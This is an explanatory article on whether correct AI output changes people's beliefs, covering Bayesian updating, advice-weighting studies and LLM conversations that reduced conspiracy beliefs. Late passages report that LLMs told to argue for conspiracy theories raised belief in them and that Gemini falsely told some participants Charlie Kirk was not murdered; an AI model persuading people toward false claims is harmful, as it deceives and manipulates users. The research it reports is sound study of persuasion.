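# Whether accurate information from AI systems changes what people believe

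## What it means for correct information to change a belief

Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI behind chatbots, now answer the public's questions about health, politics and the news. Other AI systems analyze medical images or estimate risks for professionals making decisions. Much of this output is correct, but people who see a correct answer may not end up with a more accurate belief. To test whether they do, researchers usually ask people what they think, show them an AI system's output, and ask again.

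The question matters most where there is a human in the loop, meaning a person who makes or can overrule decisions that an AI system informs. A doctor, for example, has to take good predictions into account to benefit from them and reject bad ones to act as a safeguard. Psychologists studied the same problem long before chatbots existed, using advice from strangers, statistical forecasts and corrections to news stories. Research on AI takes its measures, and most of the explanations it tests, from that earlier work.

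### The steps between an answer and a decision

Suppose a homeowner finds a brown stain on the ceiling and thinks there is a 30% chance that the roof is leaking, with condensation the more likely cause. The homeowner sends a photograph to an AI tool, which correctly answers that the roof is leaking. For that answer to change anything, the homeowner has to see it, understand it, decide how much to trust the tool, weigh the answer against the earlier 30% estimate, still hold the new belief by the weekend, and call a roofer.

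Any of these can go wrong on its own. If the answer sits under four paragraphs of caveats, the homeowner may never see it. If it reads "moisture ingress at the flashing" and the homeowner takes moisture to mean condensation, they have misunderstood a correct statement and their belief is now less accurate. Someone who has heard that such tools guess will reject the answer because of its source. Someone else may think the tool is quite good and still give too much weight to a first hunch. A belief can also change and then revert within days. And a homeowner who is fairly sure there is a leak may not call anyone, either for lack of money or because they want to be more certain first.

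A questionnaire given right after the AI's answer can show the same lack of change for most failures early in the process of changing a belief, and it can't detect later ones. So "people ignored the AI" could describe several different failures, which need different remedies. For example, clearer wording won't help a person who distrusts the source.

### How far a belief should move

Belief updating is a change in how probable one thinks a claim is after receiving new information. To say that someone updated too little, one needs a standard for how far they should have moved. The usual standard is the Bayesian benchmark, the belief a person would hold after combining prior belief and new evidence by the rules of probability. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of p becomes p/(1 − p):

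$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the tool reports a leak for 90% of leaking roofs and 10% of sound ones, a reported leak has a likelihood ratio of 9. The homeowner's 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 3.86, and converting back to a probability (3.86/4.86) gives 79%.

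What a person should believe after seeing evidence depends as much on how likely the claim was beforehand as on the evidence itself. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) give a medical case in which 2% of a population has a disease, and a test comes back positive for 96% of the people who have it and 8% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is 12, higher than the roof tool's, but a random person who tests positive has only about a 20% chance of having the disease. A patient who tests positive on a good test and still thinks they probably don't have the disease may therefore be updating correctly.

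People rarely hit the benchmark exactly. A single exponent is enough to describe how they miss it:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{w}$$

With w = 1, the person follows Bayes' rule. A w between 0 and 1 is underweighting, which means moving less towards a source's information than its reliability warrants. At 0 the person ignores the evidence, above 1 they overweight it, and below 0 they move away from it. If the homeowner gives the roof report half its weight, the ratio of 9 shrinks to 9^0.5, which is 3. The odds become 1.29 and the belief 56%. If the homeowner would pay a roofer only above 60%, the decision stays the same even though the belief has nearly doubled. A weight of about 0.57 would have been enough to reach that threshold. Whether a study counts the tool as a success can therefore depend on whether it records beliefs or decisions.

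In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) measured how people depart from the benchmark in a simple setting without other complications. They gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a question with two equally likely answers. People changed their beliefs too little when a signal was right at least two-thirds of the time, and too much when it was right less than 60% of the time. They treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at 64%. Earlier researchers had mostly reported underreaction, partly because they had hardly tested weak signals. Benjamin's 2019 survey of the field lists more than 500 experimental treatments of this type, and none used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

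The fitted curve makes perceived strength equal to 0.88 times true strength to the power 0.76. If strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which reproduces the 64% crossover, then people treat a ratio of 9 as a ratio of about 5. The homeowner would end at 68%, a weight of about 0.73, although this is an extrapolation because the participants started at 50%, not 30%. The participants had no adviser to distrust and no strongly held opinion to defend, so some shortfall is the normal response to strong evidence of any kind. A study that finds people update too little on accurate information from an AI system therefore does not by itself show an effect specific to AI.

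### What the experiments measure

Most of the experiments measure belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the change in points, which is a poor guide to how much weight someone gave the evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a belief by 26 points if it starts at 30%, to 56%, but by only 6 points if it starts at 90%, to 96%. A small average shift among people who were already near one end of the scale may therefore be a reasonable response to the evidence.

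For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they keep their original estimate and 1 if they adopt the advice outright. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, showed them another student's guess for each, and let them revise. One question asked for the year the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student guesses 1905, sees an adviser's guess of 1830, and revises to 1885. The student has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.27, which is also the average Yaniv found. The canal opened in 1869, so the best weight here would have been 0.48. Across all the questions, the best weight averaged 0.44.

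The ideal weight of advice depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person, so it is not always 1. It is also different from the w in Bayes' rule. When the two people are equally well informed, each should usually move halfway towards the other's estimate, a weight of 0.5. A low weight does not always reduce accuracy much. Yaniv's students cut their average error from 56 years to 45 with the weights they used. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all, since adding 0.17 to every weight would have improved on that result by only 3–6%, a gain too small to be statistically significant.

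Discernment is the gap between a person's belief in true claims and belief in false ones. Suppose a reader rates true headlines at 60 on average and false ones at 40, a discernment of 20. After a week of AI fact-checks, the reader rates them at 50 and 30. Average belief has fallen by 10 points but discernment is still 20, so the reader has become more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. If the ratings had instead moved to 65 and 35, average belief would have stayed the same and discernment would have risen to 30. An experimenter who showed only false headlines would have recorded a larger drop in the first case (10 points against 5) and preferred the intervention that did not improve discernment.

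### Advice from people and advice from algorithms

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) uses the term "egocentric discounting" for people's tendency to give other people's opinions less weight than their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) supports this finding. It pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. People gave more weight to better sources, but on average even advisers who seemed to be of high quality moved them less than halfway toward the advice. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

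Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can inspect their own reasons but not the adviser's. Students who knew more history gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less, which fits this explanation if they had more reasons of their own to recall. In a second study, the more knowledgeable group also gave less weight to advice the further it was from their first guess, with the weight falling from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice. Pride seems a worse explanation, because the students answered privately at a computer and earned money for accuracy. If Yaniv is right, people should discount an AI's answer about as much as a stranger's, experts should discount it most, and people should discount an answer less when it comes with its reasons.

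Algorithm aversion is a different idea, which holds that the problem is specific to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human, who in most of the studies was the participant. The model was more accurate in every study, and on the airline task the humans made nearly twice the error. But people who had seen the model perform, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even though 83% of the participants who saw both forecasters had seen the model do better. Seeing a human make larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human. Among only the participants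 who had seen the model outperform the human, the effect held in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison and was not statistically significant in the other.

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth), and varied only the label. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. They also gave more weight to advice labeled as algorithmic when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they predicted the reverse.

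The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles do. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw it make any. People's preference for an algorithm's estimate also depends on whose estimate it is compared with. In Logg's work, 88% of participants preferred it to another participant's estimate, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is attachment to one's own opinion. Expertise strengthens that attachment. A group of 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than members of the public.

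People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one random person, and others that it came from an algorithm drawing on the estimates of 314 people. The ideal weights were 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of its ideal weight. A study can therefore find that people "prefer AI" even when they lose a lot of accuracy by underweighting its advice.

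Later work suggests that neither aversion nor appreciation is a general trait. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with context and changed quickly over time. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, in which Lu and co-authors attribute the mixed reactions to whether people think the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment.

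In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021) gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either humans or an AI system, and told both groups that the source was 80% accurate. When dating paintings, people changed their answers 52% of the time for AI advice and 46% for human advice. When spotting sarcasm, which most participants expected humans to do better, they changed their answers 34% of the time for AI advice and 40% for human advice. Among those who changed their answers, the label made no significant difference to the size of the change. This suggests that judging the source and weighing the content are separate steps. An average weight of 0.3 can therefore combine many people who didn't change their answers with some who changed them a lot.

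### Unwelcome facts and old falsehoods

Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, so it distorts how people weigh evidence only selectively. We would expect the same person to reject a correction that embarrasses their own party and accept an equally good one that embarrasses the other party, regardless of the source. Egocentric discounting does not depend on which party the correction embarrasses.

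The famous backfire effect is an extreme version of motivated reasoning, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave students mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had them, which corresponds to a negative w in the weighted form of Bayes' rule. If this were common, accurate fact-checks would do harm among the people who most need them. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for it with more than 10,000 participants and 52 issues, including polarised issues where one would expect to find it, and found no correction that triggered it. This result is compatible with motivated reasoning, which requires only that people move less towards unwelcome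 facts, but it means that backfire is no longer a good default explanation when a correction fails.

Continued influence, in which people accept that a claim was false but go on using it, is a failure of the keeping step. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire, one of which mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later report said the closet had been empty. Participants remembered the correction, but many still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. The effect shrank when the reports supplied another cause. People may therefore appear fully corrected when asked directly about a claim but still rely on it when asked about its consequences. A correction that explains what happened instead should also last better than one that only says the claim is false.

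### When resistance is reasonable

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Mercier and colleagues (2010) treat wariness of what others say as useful rather than as a defect. People depend on what others tell them, but others are sometimes mistaken or dishonest, so people have developed ways of checking both the source and the content of what they hear. Mercier, in a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, connects this to the advice experiments. Discounting advice heavily can lead to worse decisions, but argument can overcome this problem because pairs of people who can exchange reasons are good at combining their opinions. On this view, a correct AI answer fails to change beliefs when people lack grounds for thinking the source competent and honest. A track record should help, and so should reasons that readers can check.

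*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants in laboratory experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but they arrive with habits from a world where trusting too much can do serious harm.

Suppose the homeowner has never used the tool and thinks it equally likely to be good (as described above) or worthless, reporting a leak half the time whether or not the roof leaks. Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance of a leak report is 70% if the roof leaks and 30% if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 2.3 instead of 9, so under Bayes' rule a leak report should raise the homeowner's estimate of the chance of a leak from 30% to 50%. An experimenter who knows that the tool is good would calculate a weight of 0.39 and record underweighting, even though the homeowner has reasoned correctly and only lacks information about the tool.

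The report should also change the homeowner's view of the tool. Leaks seemed improbable, and with a 30% prior a good tool would report one 34% of the time, against 50% for a worthless one. The homeowner's confidence that the tool is good ought therefore to fall from 50% to 40%. A neighbour who gets the same report but started out 70% sure of a leak should become more confident in the tool, going from 50% to 57%. Their opinions of the tool diverge without wishful thinking by either of them. This complicates research on motivated reasoning, because partisans who distrust an unwelcome fact-check have usually also found it implausible. To show motive, an experimenter has to vary how welcome the conclusion is while holding fixed how probable it seemed beforehand.

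The argument also applies to accepting information. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) discusses an experiment on people's use of a model's advice. The experimenters told participants that the model was 85% accurate, chose practice rounds to match, and then tested them on cases where it did much worse. They attributed the resulting errors to anchoring bias. Collins objects that participants who believed what they had been told and shown were using that information sensibly, even though it misled them.

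Ideally, people's trust in a source would be calibrated, rising and falling with how often the source is right. This requires feedback, but Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Dietvorst's forecasters fit that pattern, because they lost confidence in the better model after seeing it make mistakes. The homeowner with one stain and one photograph has no track record by which to judge the source, and will not have one until somebody inspects the roof.

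## Chatbot conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people with bad intentions. Psychologists often treat belief in such theories as the standard example of a belief that evidence cannot change. A popular explanation is that the belief meets a psychological need, such as the need for certainty, control or feeling unique, and that people who need a belief will explain away the facts against it. If so, even accurate information from a chatbot should have almost no effect on what they believe.

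A more ordinary explanation is that corrections may have failed because they answered points the reader never relied on. Committed believers tend to know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. An article about Moon rocks doesn't address the doubts of someone who thinks the landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave. An LLM can reply to whatever reason a person gives, so researchers can use one to test the two explanations against each other. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Science*, 2024), reports the best-known test.

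### The 2024 experiment

The participants were American adults who take online surveys for pay. Each typed a description of a conspiracy theory they found credible, followed by the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM from OpenAI, condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who described something other than a conspiracy theory or rated the sentence below 50.

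The participant then had a three-round conversation with the model. The researchers had given the model the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and had instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the user to give up the belief. The participant's reasons served as the opening message, so the model's first reply addressed them. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words, and the conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers told participants they were talking to an AI. At the end, the participant rated the same sentence again.

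A randomly chosen 40% of participants formed the control group. They had the same kind of conversation with the same model, but about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Their ratings show how much answers drift when people answer the same question twice, so the effect of discussing a conspiracy theory is how much further belief fell among people who discussed theirs than in the control group.

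In Study 1, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, with drops of 21% and 1% respectively. Participants in that study had first rated a list of 15 well-known theories. The researchers removed the list in Study 2, in case it had prompted people to profess beliefs they did not really hold. The difference was then 12.3 points, with drops of 19% and 3%. These figures come from the original paper, whose data have since been corrected (see below).

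These effects, 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, are large for this field. Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite an average of 0.16 across 273 earlier estimates, although most of that work had other aims, such as making people in general more resistant to conspiracy theories. A more recent meta-analysis, which Dolan (2026) summarises in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, also found only modest reductions in belief, even from fact-checks and alternative explanations.

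Most of the belief remained afterwards, though. In Study 1, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below 50 on the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The other 73% still thought the theory at least as likely to be true as false.

It is hard to say whether believers should have moved further. Suppose a believer's confidence in a theory falls by a fifth, from 80% to 64%. The odds have gone from 4:1 to about 1.8:1, so the believer has treated the whole conversation as evidence against the theory with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 4 would have brought them to 50%. A ratio of 2.25 seems low for several paragraphs of specific and correct rebuttal. But nobody can work out the true likelihood ratio of a conversation, and the believer has a fair reason to hold back, since a model instructed to argue against a theory will do so whether the theory is true or false.

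The researchers contacted Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change from the ratings people gave right after the conversation. About 14% of participants did not come back. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the treatment group would still have been 12.7 points below the control group.

Belief in conspiracy theories that were not discussed also fell, but by less. Average belief in 15 well-known theories fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. In Study 2, people who had discussed their theory were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote it and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. They were not significantly less likely to say they would join a protest in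 support of the theory, but few had intended to before the conversation. People reported these intentions minutes after the conversation, and the experiment did not record what they did later.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims that the model made in a set of representative conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The experiment provides less evidence on whether the model would also have talked people out of a true belief. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall on average, but there were only a couple of dozen of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

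### The correction and the reproductions

In June 2026 Science published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal looks into them, about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had learned some of the paper's values were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. They investigated and found that the manuscript's rules for screening participants did not match those in the analysis code, and that an error in merging files had added extra rows to the published data. They sent Science a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

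The corrected data appeared on September 29, 2026, in a new version of the public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Study 1 now has 748 screened participants, down from 774, and Study 2 has 1,346. The main analyses cover 2,044 believers who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, compared with the total of 2,190 given in the original abstract. The correction uses the ordinary standard errors from the original code instead of the robust ones described in the 2024 text, which can change the margins of error but not the estimates. The analysis of protest intentions now uses only the second of Study 2's two survey waves. In the revised abstract, the authors still report that the conversations reduced belief by about 20% and that the reduction lasted two months.

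As of early December 2026, Science does not appear to have published a formal correction. It probably will, because the archive refers to corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials.

In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said that none of the findings or conclusions would change. In the same article, Brendan Nyhan, the political scientist who co-wrote the 2010 paper on the backfire effect, reported that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. These experiments are more reassuring than any reanalysis because they collected new data, which stray rows in the old dataset cannot affect. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes another experiment that used the same procedure with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 and conspiracy theories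 about health. There is little reason to doubt the effect, but the exact 2024 figures should be treated with some caution until Science finishes its evaluation.

### Which part of the conversation matters

Besides presenting evidence, the chatbot is polite, seems to take the person seriously, writes at length and has an obvious goal. Any of these might have changed people's minds. The experiment in *Just the facts* separated their effects by giving each of 1,297 participants one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4.

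Most of the changes made no clear difference. Belief still fell when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its replies short. The effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

If the researchers split participants evenly, each version had about 160 people. That is enough to detect the disappearance of the effect, but a version that weakened it by a few points could easily have looked no different from the others. The experiment therefore shows that counterevidence was necessary, but not whether brevity or an openly declared aim, for example, slightly weakens the effect.

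Two further results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. When the researchers classified the model's tactics, only those based on reasoning statistically accounted for the change in belief. Participants who felt persuaded also mostly credited the model's evidence. However, the model's tactics depended partly on what each person wrote, and people are not always good judges of what persuaded them. The test of the version without counterevidence avoids these problems because the researchers assigned participants to it at random.

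The result fits Mercier's view that people discount advice given without reasons but respond to reasons they can check. It is also evidence against the idea that participants simply deferred to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence against that idea, since it found that the conversations also work when people think the AI is a human.

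The model in the 2024 study mostly gave accurate evidence, but participants would not necessarily have rejected inaccurate evidence. They could judge whether a reply addressed their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, but few could have checked its facts in eight minutes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that LLMs can also raise belief in a conspiracy theory when researchers tell them to argue for it.

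### Theories that are only days old

The model can draw on decades of other people's rebuttals when it argues against a theory about the Kennedy assassination, but it has none to draw on for a theory about last week's news. The psychologists Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon raised this problem in an essay that accompanied the 2024 study, according to The Star's *Why AI is better than humans* (2024).

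*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. The first began three days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Of 789 participants, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the attack, for example that someone had staged it. The second took place about a week after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and included 1,042 people who believed a conspiracy theory about the killing. Half of the participants talked about their theory with a version of Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A quarter debated cats and dogs with it instead, and the remaining quarter read a fact sheet with 15 accurate points about the event and citations to mainstream news organisations.

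The conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the pet debate in the Trump experiment and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment, roughly half the effect for older theories. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact sheet. These figures imply that the fact sheet lowered belief by only about 1.4 points more than the pet debate in the first experiment and 1 point more in the second.

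Participants who talked to the model changed their minds, while those who read 15 relevant and accurate facts barely did. This is some of the clearest evidence that accuracy alone is not enough to change beliefs. The model may have succeeded because it answered each person's own reasons, but the result does not prove this, because the conversation also differed from the list in being interactive, lasting about seven minutes, and openly arguing for a conclusion.

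The model persuaded people in the Trump conversations even though almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. It used facts and logic less often than in conversations about classic theories, and more often emphasised how much was still unknown, the need for credible sources, and questions that invited people to reflect. This can be reconciled with *Just the facts*, where persuasion without counterevidence failed, because a new theory also has little evidence in its favour, and pointing that out gives people a legitimate reason to believe it less. Costello, Rabb and colleagues also suggest that beliefs only a few days old are not yet firmly held.

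Weaker belief in a conspiracy theory did not always come with greater trust in the official explanation. In the Kirk experiment, that trust rose by 5.1 points relative to the pet debate. In the Trump experiment, it did not rise significantly, perhaps because there was hardly an official explanation to trust.

The model was also less reliable on recent events. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, seven of them with believers, Gemini wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, and removing them made no real difference to the immediate effects. Still, a chatbot that denies a widely reported death is likely to lose the trust of the believers it is meant to persuade.

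People were also more likely to abandon the survey if they had to discuss their conspiracy theory. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of that group, compared with three from the pet debate group and none from the fact sheet group. The researchers assumed that none of them had changed their beliefs. Under more pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts, the discussion's advantage over the fact sheet is no longer certain in the Trump experiment, but it remains in the larger Kirk experiment.

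The two follow-ups had mixed results on whether people become more sceptical in general. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, 270 of the original believers answered questions about it. Those who had discussed their theory had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. The Kirk follow-up was larger, with 872 believers, and the researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance. It found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church (a difference of 0.5 points). Belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had come back. The Kirk follow-up is the better test, so any general protection against new theories is probably small.

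### Antisemitic theories and the wish to please researchers

Participants can usually guess what a study like this is for. Some may lower their belief rating to please the researchers or avoid looking foolish, without changing what they think. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A control group that chats about pets does not rule it out, because that conversation gives participants no reason to think the researchers want a lower rating.

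*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, describes an experiment with a better comparison. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, has published a report on the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, about their belief, and others talked with it about working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

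That statement makes it very plain what the researchers would like to hear, so if people were just complying, it should have lowered belief about as much as the conversation did. The conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the chat about working from home and by 9.3 points relative to the bare statement, so the statement alone lowered it by about 4 points. On this estimate, demand effects could explain at most about a third of the conversation's effect.

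*Just the facts* tested a version in which the model spent a whole conversation trying to persuade people without counterevidence, and their belief did not fall. This is a good answer to the objection that a single sentence exerts less social pressure than several minutes of polite argument, after which it feels rude to concede nothing.

The participants' reasons also varied too much for a standard leaflet to address them well. Among people who believed in the "Great Replacement", a theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person.

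Rabb and colleagues found a less durable effect than the 2024 study. They surveyed 896 of the participants again after about five weeks. Average belief in the group that had discussed their theory was 82 before the conversation, 67 just after it and 70 at the follow-up, so four-fifths of the drop seemed to have lasted. But belief in the control group had also fallen by then. Such studies select people who give a high rating, and some of them are only unusually confident that day, so their later ratings tend to be lower whatever happens in between. This regression to the mean makes a simple before-and-after comparison overstate the lasting effect. Using a method meant to estimate how much of the immediate change persists, Rabb and colleagues arrived at 49%. A lasting effect of about half is still unusual for an intervention this short, but the effect may not generally be "virtually undiminished",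 as the 2024 paper described it.

The conversations had no significant effect on how favourably participants as a whole viewed Jews. Among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, ratings rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group. The researchers had planned to check whether the effect depended on people's initial view, but this subgroup is small, and when they directly compared the groups within it at the follow-up, they found no significant difference.

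### Do these beliefs meet a need?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand see their results as a challenge to theories that psychological needs are the main cause of conspiracy belief. The strong version of this view, that believers cannot respond to evidence, is now hard to defend. People who believed all kinds of conspiracy theories responded, and they did so because of the evidence. A weaker version, that psychological needs make people respond less, is harder to test.

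Strong attachment to a conspiracy theory seems to reduce the effect of evidence but not eliminate it. In the 2024 study, belief fell by 5.8 points relative to the control group among participants who gave their theory the highest possible rating for importance to their worldview, less than half the average effect. The conversations about antisemitic theories were also less effective with people who believed the most such theories and with those who viewed Jews least favourably.

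Being very confident in a theory does not seem to make people resist evidence in the way that being attached to it does. People with stronger initial beliefs changed their views about as much as others in the Trump experiment and somewhat more in the Kirk experiment. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election, and belief fell most among the strongest believers. Regression to the mean could produce some of this pattern, since the highest initial ratings have the most room to fall. But if evidence could not change the strongest believers' minds, one would expect their belief to fall least.

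Election denial is a good test case because the belief is tied to a political identity. Hopkins and colleagues tested conversations in which an AI tailored its information to the participant's claims, and others in which it also appealed to the participant's values. Both kinds lowered belief more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, with no significant difference between them. If the main obstacle were a need to protect one's identity, the added appeal to values should have lowered belief further. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports a similar result: Republicans' confidence in US elections rose lastingly after they learned the facts.

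The effects on belief in other conspiracy theories also fit poorly with the idea that people hold these beliefs to meet psychological needs. If a theory gives someone a sense of certainty or control, weakening their belief in it should leave that need unmet and make other theories more attractive. In the 2024 study, belief in other theories fell instead.

However, none of these experiments measured the needs or tested what happens when they are met in some other way. They also did not compare welcome and unwelcome conclusions that had seemed equally probable beforehand, which a direct test of motivated reasoning requires. In the 2024 study, people who trusted AI and institutions less changed their beliefs less. A supporter of the needs account could read that as defensiveness, but a reasonable person would also be less persuaded by a source they do not trust.

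Motives may also keep people from looking for good counterevidence, even if they would respond to it when shown it. In that case, the experiments would show large effects because the researchers supply the evidence, but the same people would go on believing the theory outside the experiments. This would explain why conspiracy theories commonly seem very hard to dislodge despite these results.

### Who would choose to have the conversation

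The participants in these experiments were all paid volunteers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated their experiment with respondents from Lucid, a survey company whose participants are less attentive and mostly take non-academic surveys. Belief fell by 11.0 points relative to the control group, so the effect is not limited to people who enjoy taking part in research. But the researchers note that they have not tested people who are active in conspiracy groups, and that many committed believers are unlikely to choose to talk to such a chatbot.

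The researchers' public website, DebunkBot, where anyone can try the conversation without payment, provides some evidence about who chooses to do so. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined the site's data after more than 30,000 visits. Most visitors did not finish the conversation. Among those who finished and gave their details, 68% were Democrats or leaned that way and 11.5% were Republicans, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third of those who finished did not let researchers use their data. Dollman suspects that this group includes the most distrustful visitors, who would be the most interesting to study.

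After the conversation, 61% of the visitors in the data were less certain of their theory, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. The most common pattern, seen in 9% of visitors, was a certainty rating of 100 both before and after. The site has no control group, some visitors were clearly joking, and its invitation to "test your beliefs against an AI" makes the conversation sound like a contest. The 17% should therefore not be read as a backfire effect, nor the 61% as an estimate of how well the chatbot works.

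Rabb and colleagues suggest reaching believers through search engines, social media, advertisements and people they already trust. They also warn that someone who suspects powerful institutions of manipulating the public may see an uninvited chatbot arguing against that suspicion as further proof of it. Participants in the experiments had agreed to take part, so the results cannot show how often this would happen.

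## Chatbot conversations that argue for false claims

The debunking conversations changed minds by presenting evidence, nearly all of it accurate. But the accuracy may not have mattered, since few participants could have checked it. If people respond to anything that looks like evidence, a chatbot that invents evidence should persuade them just as well.

There is a good argument that chatbots should be less persuasive when they argue for false claims. True claims usually have more evidence behind them, and someone defending a false claim has to leave things out, invent things or risk contradicting themselves. If people are as good at telling strong arguments from weak ones as Mercier thinks, they should notice some of these problems and change their beliefs less. Researchers can test this by having an LLM argue for the false side.

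### The same theories argued both ways

For their 2026 paper on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 on the usual 0-to-100 scale. The researchers then randomly assigned an LLM to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an LLM that argued for a theory was almost always promoting a false claim.

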